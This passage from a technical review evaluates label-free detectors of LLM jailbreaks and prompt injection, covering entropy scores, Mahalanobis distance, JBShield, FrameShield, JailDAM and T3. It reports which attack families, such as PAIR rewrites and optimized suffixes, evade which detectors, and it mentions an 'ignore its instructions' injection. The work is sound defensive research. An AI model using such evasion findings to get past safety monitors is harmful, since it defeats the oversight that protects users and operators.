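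However, these figures come from an appendix in which Nikolenko and colleagues seem to have chosen the direction of each score after seeing the results. The appendix lists 24 features at eight layers for each model, and all 384 averages for Llama and Gemma are above 0.5. If each model had one fixed direction, some of so many different features would almost certainly have scored below 0.5. The last-layer $\tau$ on Gemma is 0.458 in the main text but 0.553 in the appendix. They probably used whichever direction worked for each feature, and perhaps for each pair of datasets, which requires labels.

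### The reversal on matched harmless prompts

*JailbreakBench* (2024) includes 100 harmless prompts, each on the same topic as a harmful one. For example, one pair consists of a harmful request for the business model of a fake charity and a harmless request for descriptions of businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. The set is meant to reveal models that refuse too often, for instance because they react to certain words.

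When Nikolenko and colleagues used these as the harmless prompts, the average AUROC for monotonicity fell from 0.941 to 0.348 on Llama, from 0.941 to 0.347 on Qwen, and from 0.759 to 0.436 on Gemma. The results for Llama varied widely between the harmful sets:

| Harmless prompts | AdvBench | HarmBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.936 |
| UltraChat | 0.971 | 0.956 | 0.790 |
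| JailbreakBench | about 0.53 | 0.420 | 0.090 |

(The 0.53 follows from the other two values and the average.)

An AUROC of 0.348 means that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one only 34.8% of the time, so the harmless prompt usually looks more suspicious. For StrongREJECT, the AUROC is 0.090, and the harmless prompt looks more suspicious in 91% of pairs. Lowering the threshold can't fix this, because it would flag most of the harmless prompts before it reached the harmful ones. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC for StrongREJECT to 0.910, but lower the 0.999 for WildJailbreak and AdvBench to 0.001.

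Nikolenko and colleagues attribute the fall to overlap between the two groups. They say the signal reflects how a prompt is structured, not whether it is harmful, and that JailbreakBench's harmless prompts are structured like harmful ones. One of their examples is a question about how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. They don't expect more false alarms in ordinary use, where most harmless prompts are routine requests. That may be true of a shopping assistant, but questions about medical waste are also routine in a hospital.

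Overlap can't be the whole explanation. If the two groups had similar scores, AUROC would be close to 0.5, as it is for AdvBench. A value of 0.090 means that the score separates them very well, but in the wrong direction. The nine values in the table fit a single ranking from most to least suspicious, with JailbreakBench's harmless prompts and AdvBench at the top, followed by HarmBench, StrongREJECT, UltraChat and WildJailbreak. Some property of the prompts other than harmfulness increases along that ranking.

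### Prompt length as a possible cause

Prompt length is a plausible candidate. Let $R$ be the total of all rises in a trajectory and $F$ the total of all falls. The difference $F - R$ is just the first entropy minus the last, so the appendix version of monotonicity equals

$$\frac{R}{R+F} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{H_{\text{first}} - H_{\text{last}}}{2(R+F)}$$

On Llama, a low value counts as suspicious. Suppose the entropy falls by 3 nats between the start and end of a prompt and moves up or down by an average of 1 nat per step. The total movement is 10 nats over ten steps, which gives a value of 0.35, and 100 nats over 100 steps, which gives 0.485. The shorter prompt looks much more suspicious even though the overall fall is the same.

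Entropy is likely to fall near the start of a prompt, whatever its subject, because the first few predictions have little context. If the entropy then levels off, Kendall's $\tau$ will be more negative for short prompts, because the initial fall takes up more of the text. The same explanation would work for Gemma if its entropies tend to rise at the start instead.

AdvBench requests are short single sentences, and so are the JailbreakBench examples that Nikolenko and colleagues print. If StrongREJECT's requests are longer, and the UltraChat and WildJailbreak prompts longer still, length alone could produce the ranking in the table. Nikolenko and colleagues acknowledge that prompt length affects entropy, but leave a comparison with scores based on length, topic and perplexity to future work. Length would be easy to check by using the number of tokens as the score.

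### Fixing the direction without attacks

Harmless prompts alone don't reveal the direction of this score either. Nikolenko and colleagues estimated the direction from held-out data and warn that further training of a model may change it. Even labels may not be enough to determine the direction, because one learned with UltraChat as the harmless set is wrong for JailbreakBench.

A two-sided threshold, like the one in the typicality test, would remove the need to choose a direction but would add some false alarms. It would still flag JailbreakBench's harmless prompts if their trends were more extreme than those in the reference set.

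Belrose and colleagues had already tested a detector of this kind on prompt injection. They gave Pythia 12B, an open model, multiple-choice questions from nine tasks, with or without an added sentence telling it to ignore its instructions and print a particular wrong answer. The detector recorded the log-probability of each possible answer at every layer, so nobody had to choose a layer. It then used local outlier factor, a standard method that compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are. The detector learned only from prompts without the added sentence, and nobody had to specify whether high or low values indicated an attack.

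With the tuned lens, AUROC was 1.00 on five tasks and between 0.64 and 0.81 on the other four. A distance score computed from one middle layer's hidden states did at least as well on eight of the nine tasks.

*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with GPT-2 and with Llama 3 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. On the same five tasks, the average AUROC was about 0.997 for the trained lens and at least 0.995 for the plain logit lens. AUROC was much lower on questions that test knowledge. With the 70-billion-parameter model, for example, the trained lens reached 0.80 on one set of science questions and 0.67 on another.

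This design comes closer to working without labels than the entropy score does, but its task was easier. Every attack used nearly the same sentence, and the normal prompts had nothing in its place, so a detector that reacted to any added sentence would have done just as well. The design also needs a short list of possible answers, which most chatbot conversations don't have.

A lens trained without labels can also be part of a detector that needs them. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) fits a newer lens on 1,000 ordinary prompts and checks whether words such as "fake" and "injection" appear among the top ten predictions inside the model. A classifier trained on 680 pairs of clean and injected prompts then combines these checks into a score.

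## Mahalanobis distance on hidden states

A detector can also measure how far a prompt's hidden states lie from those of harmless prompts, without first turning them into predictions. Ordinary distance works badly because hidden states vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by measuring each deviation relative to the normal variation in its direction. The basic method needs only harmless data. Two 2026 detectors that adapt it to jailbreaks also use harmful prompts, and one learns from jailbreaks. Neither reliably catches jailbreaks that a language model has rewritten in natural prose.

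### From hidden states to a distance

The detector works as follows.

1. The developer chooses a layer and a way of getting one vector per prompt, usually the last token's hidden state or an average over tokens.
2. The model processes the reference set, which gives a vector $h_i$ for each of the $N$ harmless prompts.
3. The detector computes the mean $\mu$ of these vectors and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together.
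4. For a new prompt with vector $h$, it computes

$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

5. It flags the prompt if $d(h)$ is above a threshold, such as a quantile of the distances of other harmless prompts.

The last token's hidden state can contain information from the whole prompt, because the model computes it using all the earlier tokens. Averaging the hidden states of all tokens can dilute a short attack in a long prompt, as averaging does with perplexity.

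The distance has a simple link to probability. If the reference vectors follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in $D$ dimensions), then

$$-\log p(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(h)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\Sigma + \tfrac{D}{2}\log 2\pi$$

The last two terms are the same for every prompt, so prompts with larger distances are less probable. For Gaussian data, the Mahalanobis distance therefore ranks prompts exactly as the ideal score of Ruff and colleagues would.

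Le Lan and Dinh's objection to density scores applies here. Rotating or rescaling the coordinates doesn't change the Mahalanobis distance, but a model's layers also transform the space nonlinearly, which can change it. A prompt can therefore look ordinary at one layer and anomalous at the next, so the choice of layer matters.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, with mean zero and covariance

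$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1.6 \\ 1.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first number has a standard deviation of 2, the second has a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. When one is high, the other usually is too.

The points (2, 1) and (2, −1) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, at $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24. Each number is also exactly one standard deviation from its mean, so checking the numbers separately would find nothing unusual about either point. To get the Mahalanobis distance, the detector needs the inverse of the covariance:

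$$\Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{1.44}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1.6 \\ -1.6 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

For (2, 1), the squared distance is (4 − 6.4 + 4)/1.44 = 1.11, so the distance is 1.05. For (2, −1), the middle term changes sign, so the squared distance is (4 + 6.4 + 4)/1.44 = 10 and the distance is 3.16. If the data are Gaussian, about 57% of reference prompts have a larger distance than (2, 1), and only 0.7% have a larger distance than (2, −1).

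We can split the same sum by direction. The variance is 4.69 along the line where the two numbers rise together and 0.31 perpendicular to that line. The low-variance direction contributes 9.56 of the 10 units for the point (2, −1). A detector can therefore flag combinations that never occur in the reference set, but its scores depend heavily on small variances, which are the hardest to estimate.

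### From images to text

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) introduced the modern form of this method in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They worked with image classifiers, so their reference images had class labels such as "cat" or "truck". They computed one mean per class and a single covariance shared by all classes, then scored each image by its distance to the nearest class mean.

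In one test, photographs of house numbers had to be detected as anomalies by a network trained on animals and vehicles. At a false positive rate of 5%, the network's own confidence detected 32.5% of them, the Mahalanobis distance at a late layer detected 54.5%, and a weighted sum of the distances at several layers detected 91.5%. The weights came from a logistic regression on validation samples, which is one reason the original method needed out-of-distribution examples. Lee and colleagues report that they could tune the method on training data alone without losing performance, though they must then have used something made from those data in place of the anomalies.

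Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, applied the method to the kind of text models used today. Their task was to detect requests that a voice assistant doesn't support. They trained the models to sort supported requests by purpose, then measured Mahalanobis distance on the vectors the models produced. On a dataset with 150 kinds of request, this gave an AUROC of 0.984, compared with 0.914 for a likelihood ratio between two language models.

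The quality of the vectors mattered as much as the formula. On another dataset, the distance reached an AUROC of 0.976 with RoBERTa, a pre-trained text model, but only 0.871 with an older type of network.

This detector wrongly accepted "read my friend's text message" because the request is close in meaning to sending a text message, which the assistant supports. A fluent jailbreak that resembles a common harmless request could pass in the same way.

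A chatbot's harmless prompts usually have no class labels. For this case, Podolskiy and colleagues describe a version that measures the distance to the mean of all the reference data. The drawback is that a single ellipsoid must cover recipes, code and poetry, along with any prompts that fall between them.

### Too many dimensions

Each hidden state of Gemma-3-4b-it has 2,560 numbers, so the covariance matrix has about 3.3 million distinct entries. With 1,000 reference prompts, the estimated variance is exactly zero in at least 1,561 directions, because 1,000 points can vary in at most 999. The matrix has no inverse, so the Mahalanobis formula can't be used.

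Having more prompts than dimensions makes the covariance matrix invertible, but the estimate can still be inaccurate. Suppose the data are Gaussian and the developer has 5,120 reference prompts, twice the number of dimensions. The average squared distance is about 2,560 for these prompts but about 5,120 for new harmless prompts, because the estimated covariance fits random variation in the reference set. A threshold based on the reference prompts' own distances would therefore flag nearly every new harmless prompt, so the threshold should be set using prompts that weren't used to estimate the covariance. With 40,000 prompts, the size of the reference set used by Ganguly and colleagues, the gap between the two averages would be only about 7%.

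Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage, named after the statisticians Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf, makes the estimate more stable by mixing it with a much simpler one:

$$\hat\Sigma = (1-\rho)\,S + \rho\, m I$$

Here $S$ is the covariance computed from the data, $m$ is the average variance per dimension, and $I$ is the identity matrix, so $mI$ is the covariance of data that vary equally in every direction. A formula sets $\rho$, a number between 0 and 1, from the reference data, without attack examples or a validation set.

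Shrinkage pulls every variance towards the average, so none can be zero. It also makes the detector less sensitive. In the two-dimensional example, with $\rho = 0.1$, the distance of (2, −1) falls from 3.16 to 2.46, while that of (2, 1) rises only from 1.05 to 1.07.

Irrelevant dimensions also add noise, even when the covariance is known perfectly. The squared distance is a sum over all directions, and for Gaussian data in $D$ dimensions its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2D}$. Suppose an attack differs from harmless prompts in only one direction, which adds an average of 20 to its squared distance. With 10 dimensions, the standard deviation for harmless prompts is about 4.5, and the AUROC is well above 0.95. With 2,560 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 72, and the AUROC falls to about 0.58.

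*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) found this pattern in an image classifier. Out-of-distribution images that resembled the training images stood out in the 120 directions with the most variance. They looked the same as in-distribution images in the remaining directions, which still contributed much of the total distance. The total distance detected them with an AUROC of 0.75.

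Their fix, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a background score:

$$\mathrm{RMD}(h) = \min_k d_k(h)^2 - d_0(h)^2$$

The first term is the squared distance to the nearest class. The second, $d_0^2$, is the squared distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together. A direction in which the classes don't differ contributes almost the same amount to both terms, so its contributions nearly cancel. The likelihood ratio between a main model and a background model uses the same idea.

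Relative distance raised the AUROC on those images to 0.81. It also raised the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.920 on requests to a voice assistant, using a text model that had not been trained on the task. But after Ren and colleagues trained the model to sort the requests, the plain distance reached 0.979 and the relative distance 0.976. They suggest that this training had already removed most of the irrelevant features.

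The formula needs classes, which is a problem for jailbreak detection. If the harmless prompts form only one group, the two terms are identical and every prompt scores zero. The developer would have to sort the reference prompts by topic or use a broader collection of text as the background. Neither option requires attack examples, but both give the developer more choices to make.

*Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that relative distance also becomes less effective in high dimensions, where correlations are hard to estimate. Better covariance estimates can still help. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025), adjusting the covariance raised the average AUROC of the plain distance from 0.69 to 0.80 in four comparisons between similar kinds of images.

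A simpler remedy is to keep only some of the directions. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduces hidden states to the 64 directions with the most variance before computing distances. The two-dimensional example shows how much the choice of directions can matter.

| Directions used | Distance of (2, 1) | Distance of (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.05 | 3.16 |
| High variance only | 1.03 | 0.66 |
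| Low variance only | 0.22 | 3.09 |

Using only the high-variance direction makes the odd point look more normal than the ordinary one. But in Ren and colleagues' image test, the high-variance directions were the useful ones. A developer can't determine from harmless data alone which case applies to jailbreaks.

### Where jailbreaks lie

Liu and colleagues plotted how far harmless, jailbreak and plainly harmful prompts (those that make a harmful request openly) lay from a harmless reference set in four open chat models. The distances for jailbreak prompts were shifted slightly towards those for plainly harmful prompts, but lay between the two other groups and overlapped with the harmless one. Poorly chosen layers are unlikely to explain the overlap, because the researchers had used a separate set of jailbreaks to find the layers most sensitive to them.

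A detector fitted only to harmless prompts would tend to give a plainly harmful prompt a higher anomaly score than a jailbreak, although a safety-trained model usually refuses the plainly harmful prompt on its own. A threshold low enough to catch most jailbreaks would also flag many harmless prompts.

One response is to add plainly harmful prompts to the reference set as a second kind of normal prompt. The detector then flags prompts that resemble neither kind.

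Suppose a single number describes each prompt. Harmless prompts have a mean of 1, plainly harmful prompts have a mean of −1, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.2. A jailbreak at 0 is 5 standard deviations from the harmless mean, and a typical harmful prompt is 10 away. If the score is instead the distance to the nearer group's mean, the jailbreak still scores 5, but the typical harmful prompt scores 0, so the detector does not flag it.

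The detector has to model the two groups separately. If it fitted one Gaussian to all the reference prompts, the mean would be 0 and the jailbreak would get the most normal score possible.

A detector that treats plainly harmful prompts as normal doesn't block them, so the developer has to rely on the model to refuse them. The developer also needs labelled harmful prompts, which are much easier to get than examples of future jailbreaks because public collections such as AdvBench and HarmBench contain hundreds of them.

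### The rebuilt JBShield detector

*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) uses this two-group design. The original JBShield, published by another team in 2025, checks the hidden states for signs of a harmful topic and of a jailbreak. It learns from 30 examples of each attack family. The rebuilt detector, Representation Trajectory Verification, needs no jailbreak examples to fit its groups or set its threshold.

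It avoids most of the problems of high dimensions by reducing each prompt to 15 numbers. At a given layer, the detector averages the hidden states of harmful prompts and of harmless prompts, and takes the difference between the two averages. This is the refusal direction $r_\ell$, and earlier research has linked it to whether a model refuses. The detector then computes

$$F_{\ell,p}(x) = \cos\left(r_\ell,\ h_\ell^{(p)}(x)\right)$$

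for layers $\ell$ = 18, 25 and 32 of Llama-3-8B and for each of the last five tokens $p$. The cosine measures how closely a hidden state points along the refusal direction, on a scale from −1 to 1.

The reference set contains 100 harmless prompts from Alpaca and 100 harmful ones from HarmBench. Each group gets its own mean and its own covariance with Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage. The score is the distance to the nearer group, and the threshold is the 95th percentile of the scores of both groups together. (Because the two covariances differ, the nearer group isn't always the one that gives the prompt the higher probability. The log-determinant in the Gaussian formula no longer cancels.)

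Derya and Sunar tested nine kinds of jailbreak, with 50 prompts of each, and kept the same reference data throughout.

| Attack | What it does to the request | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | Encodes it in letters and digits | 100% |
| Zulu | Translates it | 100% |
| DrAttack | Breaks it into parts | 100% |
| Puzzler | Replaces it with indirect clues | 100% |
| SAA | Adds a template and a searched suffix | 100% |
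| IJP | Puts it in a jailbreak that people shared online | 96% |
| GCG | Adds an optimized suffix | 88% |
| AutoDAN | Adds readable text found by a genetic search | 72% |
| PAIR | Has another language model rewrite it | 58% |

(This AutoDAN is a different method from the one by Zhu and colleagues, despite the shared name.)

The result for human-written jailbreaks is encouraging because perplexity treats such prompts as ordinary text. It also shows that fluent jailbreaks vary in how hard they are to detect. The ones people share online are often long role-plays that look nothing like the short requests in Alpaca or HarmBench. PAIR keeps rewriting a request until it works, and Derya and Sunar say that its prompts' hidden states are close to those of harmless prompts. With only 50 prompts, the true rate for PAIR could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 71%.

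The perfect scores on Zulu and Base64 warrant more caution. The detector may have flagged these prompts only because their language or format was unfamiliar, in which case it would also flag a harmless question in Zulu. The test can't rule this out, because all its harmless prompts came from Alpaca, as did the harmless half of the reference set.

Derya and Sunar report that the original JBShield did better on PAIR (0.77) and AutoDAN (0.97). The comparison is approximate. No whole number of prompts out of 50 gives either score, so these results probably come from a different set of prompts or include harmless ones. The original detector also had examples of every attack family in the test.

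The rebuilt detector succeeded most clearly on 164 prompts with suffixes that Derya and Sunar had optimized to get past the original JBShield. It caught all of them at a false positive rate of 5% and 81% at a rate of 1%. Those suffixes were not optimized against the rebuilt detector, and attackers who optimize against this kind of detector can weaken it.

Reducing the hidden states to 15 numbers also lets the detector work with very little data. With 20 prompts in each group, it still caught all 164 suffixes. With 10, there were fewer prompts than dimensions, and shrinkage couldn't make up for that. The threshold rose from about 5 to 11, and detection fell to 79%. In this comparison, the researchers set each threshold on the test prompts themselves to give an average false positive rate of 5%, so that rate is weak evidence of how well a threshold would work on new traffic.

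Derya and Sunar also measured how much the choice of layer mattered. Layer 18 alone caught 98% of the 164 suffixes, layer 32 caught 95% and layer 25 only 69%. Using only the last token, at all three layers, caught 93%. But most of these suffixes came from a search that targeted layer 18 or layer 32, so the layers could easily rank differently on PAIR.

The threshold is set using harmful examples but no jailbreak examples. The choice of layers depends more on attacks. Derya and Sunar chose layer 18 because removing the refusal direction there weakened the model's refusals most, which they could establish with plainly harmful prompts. They chose layer 32 because they had looked at attacks and found that attack features become more pronounced there. They tested only Llama-3-8B and say a model with a different number of layers would need a new selection.

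### Anomalies in the framing

*Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) introduces FrameShield, a detector designed specifically for fluent jailbreaks. The paper distinguishes a prompt's goal, which is what it asks for, from its framing, which is how it presents the request. For example, rewriting a question about cheating in an online exam as a scene for a film script changes its framing but not its goal. FrameShield tries to isolate the framing and checks whether it is unusual.

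Hidden states mix a prompt's goal with its framing, so the researchers first trained a small network to separate them. Training required pairs of prompts with the same goal and different framings, and pairs with the same framing and different goals. The researchers started from jailbreaks made with PAIR and from harmless prompts, and had GPT-4.1 write variations. This gave 6,269 prompts, from which they formed about 87,000 pairs with a shared goal and 89,000 with a shared framing.

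The network takes a hidden state and produces two shorter vectors, $v_g$ for the goal and $v_f$ for the framing. If two prompts share a goal, training pulls their goal vectors together, and it does the same for framing. Training also discourages overlap between the two vectors and requires that together they contain enough information to reconstruct the original hidden state. It doesn't change the language model.

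FrameShield then computes the mean and covariance of the framing vectors of about 1,200 harmless prompts. It rescales the vectors so that every direction has a variance of 1, and discards the directions that originally accounted for 80% of the variance. A prompt's score is the squared length of what remains of its vector. This is a squared Mahalanobis distance that uses only the low-variance directions, as in the last row of the two-dimensional example. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the scores for harmless prompts.

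The method is described as self-supervised because the process that generated the prompts also determined which ones shared a goal or a framing, so nobody had to label the pairs by hand. But the network learned to represent framing partly from jailbreaks, all derived from a single attack method. The detector therefore still depends on attack examples, even though its final Gaussian is fitted to harmless prompts.

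One version, FrameShield-Last, uses the model's final layer. Another, FrameShield-Crit, uses the layer that best separates 125 harmless prompts from 125 harmful ones, which requires a second set of labels.

On the researchers' own collection, average accuracy over eight models was 0.73 with the final layer and 0.81 with the selected layer, compared with 0.67 for the original JBShield. Results varied a lot between models. FrameShield-Last's accuracy was 0.82 on Llama-3-8B but 0.58 on Llama-2-7B, where its F1 was 0.70. If half of the test prompts were attacks, these two Llama-2-7B figures would mean that it caught 98% of the attacks but also flagged about 82% of the harmless prompts, when its threshold was meant to allow 5%.

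FrameShield-Last has much higher accuracy on the original PAIR jailbreaks, at 0.96 on Llama-3-8B and 0.92 on Mistral-7B, but its F1 scores of 0.86 and 0.64 are less impressive. On Mistral-7B, these scores imply about 7 correctly flagged attacks and 8 errors per 100 prompts. Attacks can then make up at most 15% of the test, so a detector that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of at least 0.85.

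The comparison with other detectors on these prompts is also doubtful, because FrameShield and LlamaGuard, a guard model, seem to have been tested on different mixtures of prompts. On Llama-3-8B, LlamaGuard has an accuracy of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.75. An accuracy of 0.60 gives that F1 when every prompt is an attack. On such a test, FrameShield's accuracy of 0.96 would give an F1 of 0.98, but its F1 is 0.86.

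Judging framing alone has a more basic problem. The collection includes a harmless request for advice on protecting creative work from piracy, with the same film-script framing as the request about exams. If the network separated goal and framing perfectly, the two prompts would have nearly the same framing vector, and FrameShield would have to flag both or neither.

In practice, the separation is far from perfect. On Llama-3-8B, a prompt's framing explains 22% of the variation in the framing vector, and its goal explains 18%. Farzam and colleagues leave some overlap on purpose, because removing all of it could discard information useful for detection. But the overlap makes it hard to tell how much of FrameShield's success comes from detecting unusual framing and how much from detecting harmful goals.

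When topics such as fraud or cybersecurity were left out of FrameShield's reference set, its average accuracy on those topics fell from 0.81 to 0.74 with the selected layer but hardly changed with the final layer, from 0.73 to 0.72. Using labelled examples to choose the layer had therefore helped mainly on familiar topics. This test changed the goals but drew the framings from the same collection, so it doesn't show how FrameShield would handle a new style of jailbreak.

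## Nearest neighbours and one-class models of safe prompts

A single Gaussian is a poor fit for harmless prompts on many topics. A detector can instead measure the distance from a prompt to its closest neighbours in the reference set, or learn a boundary of any shape around that set. Trust The Typical (T3), a detector presented at a 2026 conference, combines both ideas and learns only from harmless prompts. Its AUROC is 0.97 on one collection of harmful requests but as low as 0.58 on another. Most of its tests compare harmful prompts from one source with harmless prompts from another, so a high AUROC may partly reflect the difference in source.

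### Neighbours, mixtures and boundaries

The simplest method turns every reference prompt into a vector and stores all the vectors. The anomaly score of a new prompt is the distance from its vector to the $k$-th nearest reference vector. The nearest-neighbour detector in the software library DataEval also scores the reference data and by default treats 95% of them as normal, so it can set a threshold without attack examples.

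The choice of $k$ matters most for rare prompts. Suppose the reference set contains only three questions about beekeeping. A new beekeeping question has a small score at $k = 3$, but a much larger one at $k = 5$, because its fifth-nearest neighbour is about another topic. A small $k$, however, makes the detector more vulnerable to attacks left in the reference set by mistake. If the set contains one attack, every copy of that attack scores zero at $k = 1$.

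A Gaussian mixture instead describes the reference set as several overlapping clouds:

$$p(h) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \pi_c\, \mathcal{N}(h;\ \mu_c, \Sigma_c)$$

Each cloud $c$ has its own mean $\mu_c$, covariance $\Sigma_c$ and share $\pi_c$ of the data, and the anomaly score is $-\log p(h)$. The developer can choose the number of clouds $C$ with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit to the harmless data and penalizes extra parameters. Each cloud needs its own covariance matrix, so every added cloud worsens the problem of too many dimensions.

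The third method, the one-class support vector machine (SVM), draws a boundary without estimating a density. In its usual form it computes

$$f(h) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, e^{-\gamma \lVert h - h_i \rVert^2} - \rho$$

and flags the prompt if $f(h)$ is negative. The weights $\alpha_i$ are zero for most reference prompts, so only those near or outside the boundary count. A setting called $\nu$ limits the share of reference prompts that may fall outside. With $\nu = 0.05$, that is at most 5%, so $\nu$ works much like a quantile threshold. The width setting $\gamma$ is harder to choose. A small value gives one smooth region, while a very large value puts a tiny island around each reference prompt and leaves new harmless prompts outside.

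### Reconstruction in JailDAM

An autoencoder is a small network trained to compress its input into fewer numbers and then rebuild the input from them. If it is trained only on harmless inputs, it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, so the size of the error can serve as the anomaly score.

*JailDAM* (Nian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to protect models that accept images as well as text. It targets jailbreaks that hide a harmful request in a picture, for instance as written words. Its detector uses CLIP, a separate model that maps text and images to vectors, instead of reading the protected model's internals.

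JailDAM compares each input with a memory, but the memory contains harmful concepts, not normal examples. GPT-4o wrote 40 or so short phrases for each category of harmful content, such as "phishing attempts" and "data breaches" for privacy. For a text or image with vector $E(x)$ and a memory matrix $P$, the detector computes

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{E(x)\,P^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the vector length. $Z$ shows how strongly the input matches each phrase relative to the others. The autoencoder learns to rebuild the values of $Z$ that harmless inputs produce, and the error on a new input is its score.

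The test used 528 jailbreaks from three collections and 218 harmless questions about images from the MM-Vet benchmark. The overall AUROC was 0.955, compared with 0.851 for the best competing detector.

JailDAM also changes its memory as it runs, replacing a little-used phrase with whatever is new in an incoming prompt. A separate comparison shows the effect:

| Jailbreak collection | AUROC without updates | With updates | Main results |
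|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | 0.904 | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| FigStep | 0.838 | 0.945 | 0.961 |
| JailBreakV-28K | 0.853 | 0.873 | 0.947 |

The last two columns should match, since both describe the full method, but they differ on two of the three collections. The updates might also help less in practice. Jailbreaks made up 71% of the test inputs, so there were many attacks to update the memory with, whereas most inputs in real traffic would be harmless.

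JailDAM needs a written policy on what counts as harmful, but it doesn't need examples of attacks to fit the autoencoder. However, Nian and colleagues compared eight memory sizes by how well each detected the jailbreaks, and found that 20 to 40 phrases per category worked best, so the method doesn't meet the third degree of label-freedom. All the harmless test inputs also came from a single benchmark. The next section covers a later re-test of this setup that examines this weakness.

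### How T3 describes a prompt

T3 adapts a method for images that Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *FORTE*. T3 first runs each text through three encoders, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2. Each encoder turns the whole text into one vector, and texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. T3 then scales each vector to length 1.

The encoders are separate from the protected model, so T3 works even if the operator can't access that model's hidden states, but it can't use information about how the model reacts to a prompt. If two prompts have similar embeddings but only one gets past the model's safety training, T3 will give them similar scores.

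For each encoder, T3 draws a ball around every reference prompt, just large enough to reach that prompt's $k$-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. It also draws a ball around every test prompt, just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other test prompts. It then computes four features for each test prompt:

- Precision is 1 if the prompt lies inside at least one reference ball, and 0 otherwise.
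- Density is the number of reference balls that contain the prompt, divided by $k$ times the number of reference prompts.
- Recall is the share of reference prompts that lie inside the test prompt's own ball. (This is unrelated to recall as the share of attacks caught.)
- Coverage is 1 if that ball contains at least one reference prompt, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose each vector is a single number, $k$ is 1, and the reference prompts lie at 0, 1, 2 and 4. The first three are each 1 unit from their nearest neighbour, so their balls cover −1 to 1, 0 to 2 and 1 to 3. The prompt at 4 is 2 units from its nearest neighbour, so its ball covers 2 to 6. The test batch contains two harmless prompts, at 1.4 and 2.6, and an attack at 5.5.

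| Test prompt | Precision | Density | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, at 1.4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Harmless, at 2.6 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Attack at 5.5, the only attack in the batch | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Attack at 5.5, with another attack at 5.8 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The attack lies inside the large ball of the isolated reference prompt, so its precision is 1. If it is the only attack, its nearest test neighbour is the harmless prompt at 2.6, so its own ball has a radius of 2.9 and contains the reference prompt at 4. Adding a second attack at 5.8 shrinks that radius to 0.3, and the first attack's recall and coverage both fall to zero. The first attack now looks much more anomalous, although neither its text nor the reference set has changed.

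The example also shows that the four features overlap. Precision is 1 exactly when density is above zero, and coverage is 1 exactly when recall is above zero. Precision and coverage therefore add no information to density and recall, though their yes-or-no form may make the next step easier.

### The density model

T3 randomly splits the reference set in half. It builds the reference balls from one half and treats the other half as test prompts, which shows what the features look like for harmless text. With three encoders, each prompt has 12 features. T3 fits either a Gaussian mixture or a one-class SVM to these features, and a prompt's score rises as its features become less typical. Modelling 12 features avoids the huge covariance matrices of a mixture fitted to the vectors themselves.

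The reference set has about 40,000 prompts. In the main text, Ganguly and colleagues list three sources, Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, and say the data include no harmful or toxic examples. Their appendix lists a fourth source, Anthropic's hh-rlhf. Elsewhere they explain a poor result by saying that even the "safe" half of hh-rlhf contains a lot of toxic text, including lists of profanities. If the appendix is right, the reference set isn't as clean as they claim.

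The dependence on other test prompts is a bigger practical problem. Ganguly and colleagues prove that if test and reference prompts come from the same distribution, the expected recall is $k/n$, where $n$ is the number of test prompts. With $n = 20{,}000$, half of the 40,000 prompts, the density model is fitted to recall values around $k/20{,}000$. In a batch of 32 prompts, normal recall would be 625 times higher. A prompt that arrives alone has no test neighbours, so its recall is undefined, and a chatbot would need a substitute, such as a stored batch of earlier prompts.

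Ganguly and colleagues built T3 into vLLM, a program for running language models, to check text in batches of 32 while the model was writing it. This added 1.5% to 6% to the running time. They did not measure how well this version detected harmful text.

### Results on harmful requests

The main test on harmful requests used six collections. The harmless prompts came from the same sources as the reference set. The last column gives results for PolyGuard, a guard model.

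| Collection | T3 with mixture, AUROC | T3 with SVM, AUROC | PolyGuard, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.968 | 0.958 | 0.867 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.759 | 0.862 | 0.790 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.828 | 0.759 | 0.850 |
| HarmBench | 0.758 | 0.810 | 0.860 |
| BeaverTails | 0.728 | 0.608 | 0.807 |
| XSTest | 0.679 | 0.580 | 0.801 |

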